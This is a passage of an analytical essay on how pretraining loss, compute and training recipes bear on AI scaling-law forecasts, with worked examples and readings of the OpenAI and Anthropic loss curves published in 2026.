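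| The loss is near its floor | Losses match the law, but almost nothing is left above E | With a floor of 0.600, tenfold increases in compute give 0.612, 0.606 and 0.603 |
| One run failed | One model is above the curve, and a repeat or a later model is back on it | 100 units, loss 0.814; after a repair, 100 units, loss 0.790 |

These can happen together, and they call for different responses. A developer may add less compute because it is short of money, chips or electricity, or because it prefers to spend more on post-training. Adding less compute for these reasons is not evidence against the scaling law, and neither are falling returns.

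A loss near its floor is an extreme case of falling returns, and it is easy to announce too early. In the worked example, the exponent a is so small that the loss would come within 0.01 of the floor only after about 6 × 10^14 units of compute. If real losses flattened long before that, the law might have stopped holding, or the floor might be higher than the fitted value. The data would look much the same in either case for some time, so an institute could report that the models were falling short of the forecast well before it could explain why.

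An institute that sees only the final loss would also find it hard to tell a failed run from a real shortfall. When Marin scaled up an existing recipe to 32 billion parameters, it saw many more sudden jumps in loss than before, although training otherwise behaved as expected for about 70,000 steps. A second run would show whether the shortfall was real, but repeating a run at the largest scale is so expensive that a developer may never do it.

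Bergsma and colleagues rescaled the loss curves of training runs by dividing each curve by its final loss and plotting it against the fraction of training completed. The curves for models of different sizes then followed almost the same line, as long as the researchers matched the learning-rate schedule, the number of tokens per parameter and one setting of the optimizer, the procedure that updates the parameters. In a run with 1.8 billion parameters, a numerical fault made the curve drift away from the shared line well before the raw loss began to rise. An institute that had the curves of a developer's smaller runs could look for the same kind of drift in a disappointing large run.

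### Changes of recipe

The model in the worked example could have reached 0.814 in yet another way. It might have used only 10 units, with a new recipe that needs a third as much compute to reach any given loss. It would then do as well as a model with 30 units and the old recipe. In the formula, the new recipe multiplies compute by three, which shifts the whole curve:

L(C) = E + k·(3C)^(−a)

Microsoft AI calls this multiplier the efficiency gain. Its engineers fit a scaling law to the old recipe's ladder and work out how much compute the old recipe would need to match the new model's loss. They divide that by the compute the new model used. A result of 1.3 means the old recipe would need 30% more compute.

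Gains over several years can be much larger. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models with public recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At a budget of 10^19 FLOP, newer data cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 12.0, and better models and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. These gains were mostly independent, so together they come to a factor of about 44. Patel and Han acknowledge that data may matter less at larger scales, because large models have enough capacity to absorb poorer text. They measured ability with ten benchmarks instead of loss because they considered loss on a fixed text an unfair comparison between models trained on different data.

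Anyone who plots several generations of models on one chart is therefore looking at the effects of compute and of better recipes combined. Suppose that a developer multiplies its compute by ten with each new model. Its recipe also becomes three times as efficient each time, until the fourth model, when the recipe stops improving:

| Model | Training compute (units) | Efficiency relative to the first recipe | Loss |
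|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 0.814 |
| 3 | 100 | 9 | 0.752 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 9 | 0.721 |

Compute has lowered loss exactly as the law predicts, and only the improvement in recipes has stopped. An analyst who fitted a single curve to models 1 to 3 would expect a loss of 0.708 from model 4 and would report a shortfall, without distinguishing stalled recipes from a weaker effect of compute. The two problems have different causes and perhaps different remedies.

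The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose a new recipe is three times as efficient as the original in small runs, and its own ladder predicts 0.770 for a model with 100 units. The model reaches only 0.789. The original recipe would have achieved the same result, so the model looks normal on a chart of the whole series, even though the new recipe's advantage has disappeared.

For an earlier generation of models, Microsoft AI compared a data mix heavy in science and mathematics with one heavy in code. In smaller runs, the science-heavy mix gave a lower loss on held-out science text. In the largest models, with 23 billion parameters used per token, the code-heavy mix overtook it partway through training. The team suspected the cause was two science sources with many near-duplicates, which had helped small models more than large ones. Changing the recipe can therefore change the slope of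 the curve as well as its position, so a multiplier measured in small runs may not hold in large ones.

The data mix also determines which kinds of text a model predicts best. Microsoft AI trained 183 models on 61 mixes and found that, among the best of them, a lower loss on code came with a higher loss on web pages. Raschka expects some future gains in pretraining to come from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to include. If a company measures loss on code, as OpenAI does, adding code to the training mix could lower the reported loss without extra compute.

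Companies sometimes knowingly choose a training recipe that gives a higher loss for the same compute. A small model is cheaper to run, so they often train one on far more text than would make the most efficient use of training compute. Bergsma and colleagues estimate that going from 20 tokens per parameter to 234 allows a model to be 62% smaller at the same loss, but takes 67% more compute. In the worked example, a 100-unit model trained this way would have a loss of about 0.799 instead of 0.789. An analyst who didn't know the company had chosen this recipe would record a shortfall of 0.010.

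Comparing predicted with actual loss within one recipe removes most of these complications. The small models and the large one share their architecture, data mix and number of tokens per parameter, so a change in any of these cannot explain a gap between predicted and actual loss. The models also need to match in how they repeat data. A large model may have to train on some of its data several times, while a small one can finish training without repeating any. Microsoft AI therefore limits the data available to its small models so that they repeat text in the same way as the large model will.

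If an institute had such a ladder for each generation, it could also separate progress due to compute from progress due to the recipe. In the table above, model 2 does as well as a model trained with the first recipe on 30 units of compute, and model 3 does as well as one trained with that recipe on 900. Each generation's improvement is therefore equivalent to using thirty times as much compute, with a factor of ten coming from compute itself and a factor of three from the recipe. By tracking both factors, the institute could see which one was slowing down.

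### How well the data can fix the curve

The examples so far assume that everyone knows the scaling law's constants, E, k and a. In practice these are estimates, and they can be far off, as they were for the best-known scaling law.

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find out how a developer should divide compute between a bigger model and more text. Their law, usually called the Chinchilla law after a model they trained, treats the two separately:

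L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is still the loss floor. A and B set the sizes of the two removable parts of the loss, and α and β set how fast each part shrinks. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the position and colour of the dots in a published chart, then refitted the formula.

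| Quantity | Original fit | New fit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss floor, E | 1.69 | 1.82 (0.03) |
| Exponent for model size, α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| Exponent for data, β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |

The 2022 team later confirmed that a poorly chosen setting had made its fitting program stop too early. The same fault made the results look far too certain. The team had reported a range only 0.001 wide for the exponent that sets how fast the best model size grows with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the check with its own method of reading the chart and obtained a range about 0.045 wide.

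The main practical advice, to increase model size and data in equal proportion, still stands. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that it holds up well under various changes to the analysis. But detecting a slowdown requires predicting the loss itself, often far beyond the existing data, and the two fits give different predictions.

For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, well inside the range of the original experiments, both formulas predict a loss of 2.53. For a model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, which would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the original formula predicts 1.79 and the corrected one 1.88. If a real model of that size reached 1.84, its loss would be worse than the original formula predicted but better than the corrected one did. This is a very long extrapolation, to more than 2,000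 times the compute of any run in the original experiments, but an analyst could not have detected the problem from the results for small models.

The floor and the exponent are hard to estimate because each can compensate for an error in the other. A high floor that the loss approaches quickly and a low floor that it approaches slowly look almost the same over a limited range. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that an error in the floor can distort the exponents too. The worked example is sensitive enough to show this. Suppose that the three models had losses of 0.900, 0.838 and 0.789, and that the middle figure was uncertain by 0.002 in either direction:

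| Loss of the 10-unit model | Fitted floor | Fitted exponent | Units needed to reach a loss of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.836 | 0.66 | 0.13 | about 550,000 |
| 0.838 | 0.60 | 0.10 | about 60,000 |
| 0.840 | 0.50 | 0.07 | about 18,000 |

Changing one measurement by about a quarter of a percent moves the estimated floor by 0.06 or 0.10, and the highest resulting estimate of the compute needed is thirty times the lowest. The forecasting errors in ArchSpace and Delphi were also about a quarter of a percent. An institute with data on three of a company's flagship models therefore could not usefully estimate the floor.

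Larger datasets have the same weakness. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined four real scaling ladders, including the Chinchilla data and Delphi. For each, they searched for fits that matched the data at least as well as the one the standard method produces, then extended all of these fits to 300 times the largest training compute. The fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder. Part of this spread arose because the standard method often misses the best fit, but a better search would not remove all of it. In an artificial dataset, two fits scoring within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of about 75.

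Delphi's forecast was almost exactly right, even though its data allowed other answers. One accurate forecast is therefore evidence that the forecaster made good choices, but not proof that the data allowed only one answer. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend reporting the whole range of predictions from fits that are nearly as good as the best one. Their program found each end of that range at a given point in under a minute for a law with three unknowns, like the one in the worked example. The Chinchilla law has five unknowns, and they didn't have enough compute to guarantee a range at the precision they wanted.

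Collecting more small runs helps less than one might hope. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) independently estimated a scaling law several times, each time from 128 runs at each of four small model sizes. The estimates agreed well near the data, but their floors varied widely. The choice of floor can also change which recipe looks better. When the researchers compared two versions of the architecture and let each have its own floor, the weaker one appeared to overtake the other at sizes larger than any they had tested, but it never caught up when they assumed the same floor for both.

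The developer also has to tune the small models properly, because they are much more sensitive than large ones to settings chosen before a run, such as the learning rate. When Lourie and colleagues tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, no scaling law appeared. With 64 they could see one, and with 256 it became accurate. Careless tuning could produce a false alarm. If it leaves the smallest models with higher losses than they should have, the fitted curve falls too steeply, the forecast for the large model is too optimistic, and a good model seems to fall short.

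An institute should judge a missed forecast by how far it extrapolated and by the pattern of errors across models. According to *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), the uncertainty in a forecast grows with the logarithm of the distance from the small runs, and uncertainty about the floor adds to it. A forecast for ten times the compute of the largest small run therefore deserves more trust than one for a thousand times. Random errors should fall on both sides of the curve. If successive models land above it by growing amounts, the law may be missing something, such as a change in the data or a real change in how the models scale.

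The miss also has to be compared with the usual errors of good forecasts. In the worked example, the shortfall of 0.025 is about 3% of the predicted loss, at least six times the largest error in ArchSpace or Delphi. A miss that large would be hard to explain as a fitting error if the forecast was registered in advance and based on a well-tuned ladder. A miss of 0.5% would be much weaker evidence, even though at 100 units it corresponds to wasting about a fifth of the compute.

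## A test on the curves OpenAI and Anthropic published

The losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 can be used to test how much an analyst can learn from losses and dates alone. In the eight days after OpenAI's release, readers proposed at least five explanations for the shape of its curve, most of which depend on compute figures that only OpenAI has.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's chart goes back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki's post gives approximate numbers for a few of the losses, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Mowshowitz describes how several other models compare.

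| Model | Released | Loss on OpenAI's held-out code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | similar to GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | little different from GPT-4 |
| GPT-5.3 | 2026 | start of a new series of improvements |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | similar to GPT-4.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | far below GPT-5.2 |
| Internal model | Unreleased | lower still |

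Pachocki also writes that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses are low because code is so regular. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5, and a loss of 0.76 to about 2.1.

OpenAI keeps the repository that holds this code out of its training data, according to an account of GPT-4.5's training by Weights & Biases, a company that sells software for tracking training runs. OpenAI admits that the held-out set is small, as Mowshowitz notes, but the small size probably adds little noise. If the penalties for single tokens had a standard deviation of 2, an average over 100,000 tokens, or perhaps 10,000 lines of code, would have a standard error of about 0.006. The true error is larger because neighbouring tokens in code are related. But every model is tested on the same tokens, so much of the error cancels when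 an analyst compares two models. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 is far too large to be noise of this kind. The bigger risk is that a small set represents only a few kinds of code.

### The break in February 2026

For METR, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses. The lines meet at a date b, and the fitting procedure chooses that date along with the two slopes:

- before b: L(t) = c − 0.022·(t − b)
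- after b: L(t) = c − 0.156·(t − b)

Here t is the date in years and c is the loss at the break. In the best fit, b falls in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. METR left OpenAI's internal model out of the fit.

The slower rate is an average over uneven progress. A fall of 0.022 a year adds up to less than 0.09 from GPT-3.5 to the break, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was about 0.08. Most of the period's progress therefore came at the start. A line starting at GPT-4 would have been nearly flat, apart from the dip at GPT-4.5.

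The early slope is the denominator of the 7.1 ratio, and it is so small that a slight change in it changes the ratio a lot. If the slope were 0.016 instead of 0.022, the ratio would be almost ten. METR has since given a range of four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The existence of a break is more certain than its size, since even at the low end of the range, loss fell four times as fast in 2026 as before.

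The noise in release dates also matters more here, because a delay of two or three months considerably changes a slope measured over only nine months. An unreleased model has no such delay, so its date is not comparable with the others. Several products can also share one pretraining run, in which case the later ones add no information about pretraining. An institute could solve both problems by asking for the start and end dates of each run along with the compute.

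### Anthropic's curve

When Kaplan published Anthropic's losses on 4 December, a chart of OpenAI's losses appeared alongside them. Loss falls over time on both. METR then updated its analysis, and Techkoll reports that METR found signs of faster progress in 2026 at Anthropic too, though they were less clear than at OpenAI. This is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat, so Anthropic's curve bent less.

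The companies used different datasets, so an analyst can't compare their loss levels. The slopes are more useful, but they depend on how each company splits text into tokens. If Anthropic's software cut a given text into 25% more tokens than OpenAI's did, each of Anthropic's losses would be 20% lower than on OpenAI's scale, and so would each yearly fall. The ratio of a company's later slope to its earlier one would not change, because the same factor applies to both. An analyst can therefore compare when each curve bent and how sharply, but can't tell which company's models predict text better or which company improved more in absolute terms.

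This comparison, though limited, bears on the plateau reports of November 2024, which seemed to describe an industry-wide problem. If extra compute had stopped lowering loss for everyone, Anthropic's curve should have flattened along with OpenAI's, and it did not. That favours an explanation specific to OpenAI. Anthropic's loss may still have fallen more slowly than the scaling law predicted for the compute used.

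Someone outside Anthropic may have seen its losses before they were public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspected that the unredacted version of METR's October report on Anthropic contained them. He had no inside information and reasoned only that METR would naturally have looked at such a figure.

### Doubts about the measurement

Before asking why OpenAI's loss fell, an analyst would have to rule out a change in how it was measured. Mowshowitz mentions a concern about tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, which has a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens. OpenAI switched to o200k, which has roughly 200,000, with GPT-4o in 2024. A larger vocabulary tends to cut the same text into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token even if the model predicts just as well.

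If OpenAI did not correct for the switch to the o200k tokenizer, its newer models are better relative to GPT-4 than the curve shows. Suppose o200k cuts the held-out code into 5% fewer tokens. A newer model with a loss of 0.90 would have scored about 0.855 with the old tokenizer, so the real improvement on GPT-4 would be about 0.055 even though the curve looks flat. With the correction, the early slope would be steeper, and METR's ratio would drop from seven to roughly four. A single switch in 2024 cannot produce a break in 2026. At most, it would make the plateau before the break look flatter than it was.

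To settle this, the institute would need to know how many tokens each tokenizer splits the held-out code into or, better, the total penalty per byte. Compute figures would not settle it. OpenAI could easily supply either figure, and both would reveal much less about its business than compute would.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape could be an artefact of measurement. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) takes up one version of this criticism. OpenAI measures loss on code, and companies now emphasise code more in training than they used to, so the newest models might have improved a great deal on code and much less on everything else.

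To test whether the choice of text matters, Ivanov used 19 reasoning models with publicly downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured their base models' losses on three collections of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous material), all newer than the models' training data, and adjusted for differences in tokenizers. Losses on the three collections correlated strongly, so Ivanov concludes that OpenAI's choice of code probably doesn't matter much.

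The result makes Ord's explanation less likely but does not exclude it. Ivanov's models differ enormously in size, and larger models usually predict every kind of text better, which alone would produce a strong correlation between loss on code and loss on prose. Ord is concerned about a change over time in one company's training data, which could be real even though the correlation across companies and sizes is high. Microsoft AI found that its best data mixes involved a trade-off between loss on code and loss on web pages, which suggests that such a change could have a visible effect. Mowshowitz also doubts that the curve's shape is an artefact but accepts that it could be.

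Knowing how much compute each model used would help explain the fall in loss. If OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 with many times the compute of GPT-5.2, the scaling law alone might account for most of it. If both models used similar compute, the fall must come from a change in the training recipe, and an obvious candidate is more code in the training data. The institute could then ask what share of each model's training compute was spent on code, and what loss the same models reached on ordinary prose. If loss fell on code but not on prose, that would confirm Ord's suspicion.

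The age of the held-out code could also affect the comparison, because a model can't have learned the conventions of a programming library that appeared after its training data ended. If OpenAI took the code from its repository in 2026, the newest models would have an advantage over GPT-4 that didn't come from scale. But that would make GPT-5.2 look better than GPT-4, so it can't explain why the two had nearly the same loss.

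### Catching up

The pseudonymous LessWrong author gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that publicly known events at OpenAI explain most of the break. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. A model code-named Spud followed in about March 2026, close to the date of the break in METR's fit. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

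The timing of the later models also fits. gw infers from the labels on OpenAI's chart that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model from the same pretraining run, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI published that solution in September, so the run must have ended by then, five or six months after Spud. Outsiders usually estimate that a company's largest training runs take three or four months. OpenAI therefore had time to repair its pretraining, apply the accumulated research, and scale up in a few steps that may have overlapped, using computing power it already had but had not yet used for this.

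gw does not claim to have proved any of this. The argument is that it should be the default explanation, which more dramatic ones have to beat, and gw criticises METR for leaving it out.

gw's account can be tested against the training compute of the largest run OpenAI completed in each half-year from 2023 to 2026. If gw is right, this compute grew little until early 2026, with GPT-4.5 as the main exception, and then increased in several quick steps. If it had grown steadily through 2024 and 2025 while loss stayed flat, gw would be wrong.

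The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, entirely because of OpenAI. Anthropic had a similar doubling in late 2025. If the whole field had sped up both times, it would now be improving four times as fast as before, and it isn't. Each company seems to have sped up once, and nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic made the same change to its training later than OpenAI did. The break in OpenAI's loss curve could likewise show one company catching up rather than the whole field speeding up, and Anthropic's steadier curve fits that reading.

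Raschka's view is compatible with gw's. He thinks OpenAI's chart supports what he had been saying since 2025, that pretraining was getting less attention than reinforcement learning but was not plateauing. This makes sense if he means what pretraining could achieve if a company invested in it, rather than what OpenAI's products achieved in a given year. The chart shows that GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4 almost three years earlier, which would otherwise suggest a plateau.

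GPT-4.5 is the model to examine because it was larger than its predecessors and, in the middle of the flat period, reached a loss that OpenAI did not match again until 2026. If that loss was what the scaling law predicted for its compute, pretraining was still delivering the expected returns in early 2025, and Raschka was right. If the model used far more compute than the law predicts for that loss, the plateau reports were at least partly right.

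### Speeding up

Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI's pretraining changed little until late 2025 and then improved a lot, but thinks the release should increase confidence that AI capabilities are progressing faster and will probably continue to do so. OpenAI also describes the 2026 losses as a steep acceleration, and overfeed.news reports that OpenAI thinks a similar burst of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027.

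The disagreement with gw is mainly about whether progress will slow. If a company is catching up, its progress should slow once it has used its stock of research and spare computing power, but it need not slow if the company's research is speeding up. Loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months at METR's faster rate, compared with more than two and a half years at the earlier rate. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, so the two forecasts differ by more than two years on when those capabilities could begin to appear.

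An invented example shows which records would distinguish them. Let GPT-4's training compute be 1 unit, and suppose that its recipe follows L(C) = 0.60 + 0.31·C^(−0.10), which gives the correct loss of 0.91 at 1 unit. To reach 0.76 with that recipe would take about 750 units. A developer with a better recipe needs less, and there are many ways to divide the factor of 750 between compute and recipe:

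| | Catching up | Speeding up |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of the best recipe in the laboratory, end of 2025 (GPT-4's recipe = 1) | 22 | 22 |
| Efficiency of the best recipe, September 2026 | 47 | 188 |
| Growth in efficiency during 2026 | 2.1 times | 8.5 times |
| Training compute of the September model (GPT-4 = 1) | 16 | 4 |
| Loss of the September model | 0.76 | 0.76 |

In the catching-up column, recipes have become three times as efficient every year since March 2023, and research kept that pace in 2026. OpenAI finally used its best recipe in a large run, and the September model took 16 units of training compute. In the other column, research sped up and the model took only 4 units. A chart of loss by date is the same in both cases, but an analyst who knew the model's training compute could tell which column was closer to the truth.

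The factor of 750 depends heavily on the invented loss floor. With a floor of 0.50 instead of 0.60, and a curve that still passes through GPT-4, the factor drops to about 95. An institute could not infer OpenAI's compute from its losses because it would not know the floor.

Tenobrus, a METR employee posting in a personal capacity, leans towards the view that recipes matter most. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Tenobrus writes that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from compute efficiency rather than the amount of compute. If that is true of OpenAI's 2026 models, their compute should have grown much less than the fall in loss would suggest.

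Even with the compute figures, a large gain in efficiency would not prove that research had sped up, because OpenAI might only just have started using old ideas. To see when the company found each improvement, the institute would need dated results from small test runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that those results might mislead too, because some improvements do little or nothing in small runs and become more valuable as compute grows. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a change of architecture makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. Test runs in 2024 and 2025 could have shown modest gains from ideas that produced much larger gains in the first large run of 2026. Davidson wants AI companies to publish data on how their efficiency gains vary with scale.

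Two pairs of models on OpenAI's chart can be used to measure efficiency gains without knowing the loss floor. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, and so did GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5. When two models reach the same loss on the same text, the ratio of their training compute is the gain in efficiency, so there is no need to fit a scaling law. Suppose GPT-5.2 took a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Efficiency would have grown tenfold in two and three-quarter years, or by a factor of about 2.3 a year. If GPT-5.5 took a fifth of GPT-4.5's compute, efficiency would have grown fivefold in the year or so between them, which would mean that progress had sped up.

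So four numbers would do much to settle the argument between gw and Mowshowitz, though the comparison would still be imperfect. Under the invented law, a difference of 0.01 between the losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 corresponds to about 40% more compute, so the losses must be very close to count as "nearly the same". The tokenizer also changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though not between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5. And if OpenAI trained the newer models on extra text to make them cheap to run, the extra compute would hide part of the gain.

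### What an institute would have seen in late 2025

If OpenAI had shared its dated losses confidentially with the UK AI Security Institute in December 2025, the institute's analysts would have seen a large improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. They would have seen almost none between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, with the exception of GPT-4.5.

They would have read the chart after a year of talk that pretraining was hitting a wall. Caputo (2025), a researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, wrote in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that January that growing evidence suggested pretraining "may be hitting a wall" and that companies were turning to other methods, such as having models reason at length before answering. Caputo also pointed out that planned laws in the United States, the EU, Britain and China were largely based on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were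 the way to more capable models. A confidential chart from OpenAI would have looked like inside confirmation that pretraining was stalling.

AI progress as a whole would not have appeared to halt. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Post-training had taken over from pretraining as the main source of progress, at least at OpenAI. Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning. But the chart does not show whether OpenAI had tried larger pretraining runs and found them disappointing, so the natural conclusion that pretraining could add little more was only an assumption.

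With the same invented law, and a loss of 0.90 for the newer model, at least three histories fit the chart:

| History | Compute of the newer model (GPT-4 = 1) | Efficiency of its recipe (GPT-4's = 1) | Loss the law predicts | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling stopped working | 30 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Large runs failed, and the company released a model of the old scale | 1.4 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
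| The company used a better recipe to make a cheaper model | 0.35 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

On a chart of loss by date, all three histories appear as a fall from 0.91 to 0.90 over almost three years. With the compute column, the institute could immediately distinguish the history in which scaling stopped working from the other two. If it had learned that GPT-5.2 took 30 times GPT-4's compute, it would have had strong evidence of a shortfall. If the figure had been close to GPT-4's, it would have known that the model did not test scaling, because OpenAI had not scaled up.

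But compute figures for released models would not explain why OpenAI had not done so. Companies release models from runs that succeed, so these figures leave out the failures, which on gw's account were the most important development of those two years. A large run can fail because of faulty software, unstable training or bad data. It can also go smoothly but end with a loss too high to justify the cost of using the model. In both cases the company might drop the model and release a smaller one. An engineering failure is weak evidence of what the next attempt will achieve, but a smooth run that still fell short would be the evidence of a plateau that people were looking for in 2024.

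The institute would therefore have had to ask for the compute and loss of every large run, along with the forecast from smaller runs and, for the runs OpenAI abandoned, the reason for stopping. A company has little incentive to volunteer these records and is unlikely to publish them. They therefore justify a confidential channel better than the compute of successful models does, since a company could add that to the next version of its chart.

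The one clue in the dated curve was that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-5.2, which came out ten months later. Pretraining could not have reached its limit at GPT-4's level, because a larger model had done better. The return to a higher loss with GPT-5.2 suggests that OpenAI had chosen a cheaper model or had not managed to build on the larger one. The analysts could not have known whether GPT-4.5's improvement was a good return on its compute. Under the invented law, a model with ten times GPT-4's compute should have a loss of about 0.85. A result close to that would have been evidence, ten months before the end of 2025, that scaling still worked. A result of 0.88 would have meant that OpenAI had used ten times GPT-4's compute for an improvement that should have taken less than three times as much.

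A second company's curve would also have helped, even without compute figures. Anthropic's loss was still falling in 2025, so an institute with both curves would have had reason to doubt that pretraining had stalled everywhere. It could then have asked OpenAI what was different there.

The two explanations of the flat curve also implied different forecasts. If scaling had stopped working, officials could expect pretraining to contribute little in 2026. If OpenAI had failed to scale, they should have expected a sudden improvement whenever it solved its problems, and the improvement would be larger the longer its unused research and computing power had accumulated. The break in METR's fit came about two months later.

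## What pretraining loss leaves out

If an institute obtained all the records described so far and found that a company's newer models fell short of the scaling law, it could report that pretraining had stalled at that company, but not that AI progress had stalled. Pretraining loss measures a model that almost nobody uses. Customers use the post-trained model, which may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI acknowledges that this reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity, according to overfeed.news.

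### Models with the same loss

In the December article, Kaplan compared losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number. The losses and AECI scores below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the article. The last column gives the public scores and uncertainty ranges from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

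| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Epoch AI's ECI (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 (117.9–130.6) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 (139.9–143.8) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 (143.9–148.9) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 (131.4–139.3) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 (fixed by definition) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 (129.0–139.1) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 (138.1–143.5) |

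OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. They scored 15.5 and 22 points higher than GPT-4o with practically the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. If OpenAI had been barred from training models with a loss below 0.89, it could have trained o3 but not the weaker GPT-4.5.

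Scores rose 10.5 points across Anthropic's three Sonnet models in eight months, without any change in loss. Epoch AI's range for Claude 3.6 Sonnet (the usual name for an October 2024 upgrade) includes its predecessor's score, so only the rise to Claude 3.7 is clear. The ranges for o3 and GPT-4.5 do not overlap.

Comparing GPT-4.5 with o3 somewhat understates the benefit of pretraining, because GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model. GPT-4o is a better comparison. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and its AECI score was 10 points higher, so better pretraining apparently helped, though reinforcement learning helped more. The table doesn't show how GPT-4.5 would have scored with o3's post-training.

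The same pattern appears in newer models. When Anthropic went from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 between June and August 2026, the loss fell only from 0.250 to 0.248, but the AECI score rose from 169.9 to 174.6. An internal model from August has a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but a slightly lower score (175.8 against 177.4), though a score gap that small could be noise.

### Progress while loss stands still

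While OpenAI's pretraining loss stayed nearly constant, its best model's score on Epoch AI's index rose from 128.3 with GPT-4o in May 2024 to 152.0 with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, or about 15 points a year.

Ivanov has estimated how much of this progress is independent of loss, using the 19 open-weight reasoning models described earlier. The estimate comes from fitting a formula of this kind:

ECI = a − b·L + c·t

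- L is the loss of the base model (the model before post-training), adjusted for differences in tokenizers.
- t is the release date of the finished model, in years.
- a, b and c are constants that the fit determines.

The constant c gives the yearly gain in score for models with equal loss. Ivanov estimated it at 6.9 points, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0, and the formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. The best open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era. The gain at equal loss is 52% of that rise, with an interval of 35 to 75% that reflects the uncertainty in both numbers.

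If this relationship held and loss stopped falling for every developer's models, the index would keep rising at about half its usual speed. Ivanov applies the same reasoning to OpenAI's suggestion of common limits on loss and concludes that a cap could at most halve the rate of progress.

The estimate covers only 18 months, and Ivanov left out DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese model, because it did not fit on the available machine. Restricting the data to one company's models can change the result noticeably, though 52% stays within the error bars. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to closed models, especially if a cap on loss left post-training and longer reasoning as the only ways to improve them.

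The date term also includes anything else that improved over those 18 months. For example, open-weight developers can train on the output of stronger closed models and so inherit some of another company's post-training. OpenAI's 15 points a year at flat loss is more than twice Ivanov's figure, which suggests the share varies a lot between companies and periods, so an institute should not use 52% as a fixed conversion rate.

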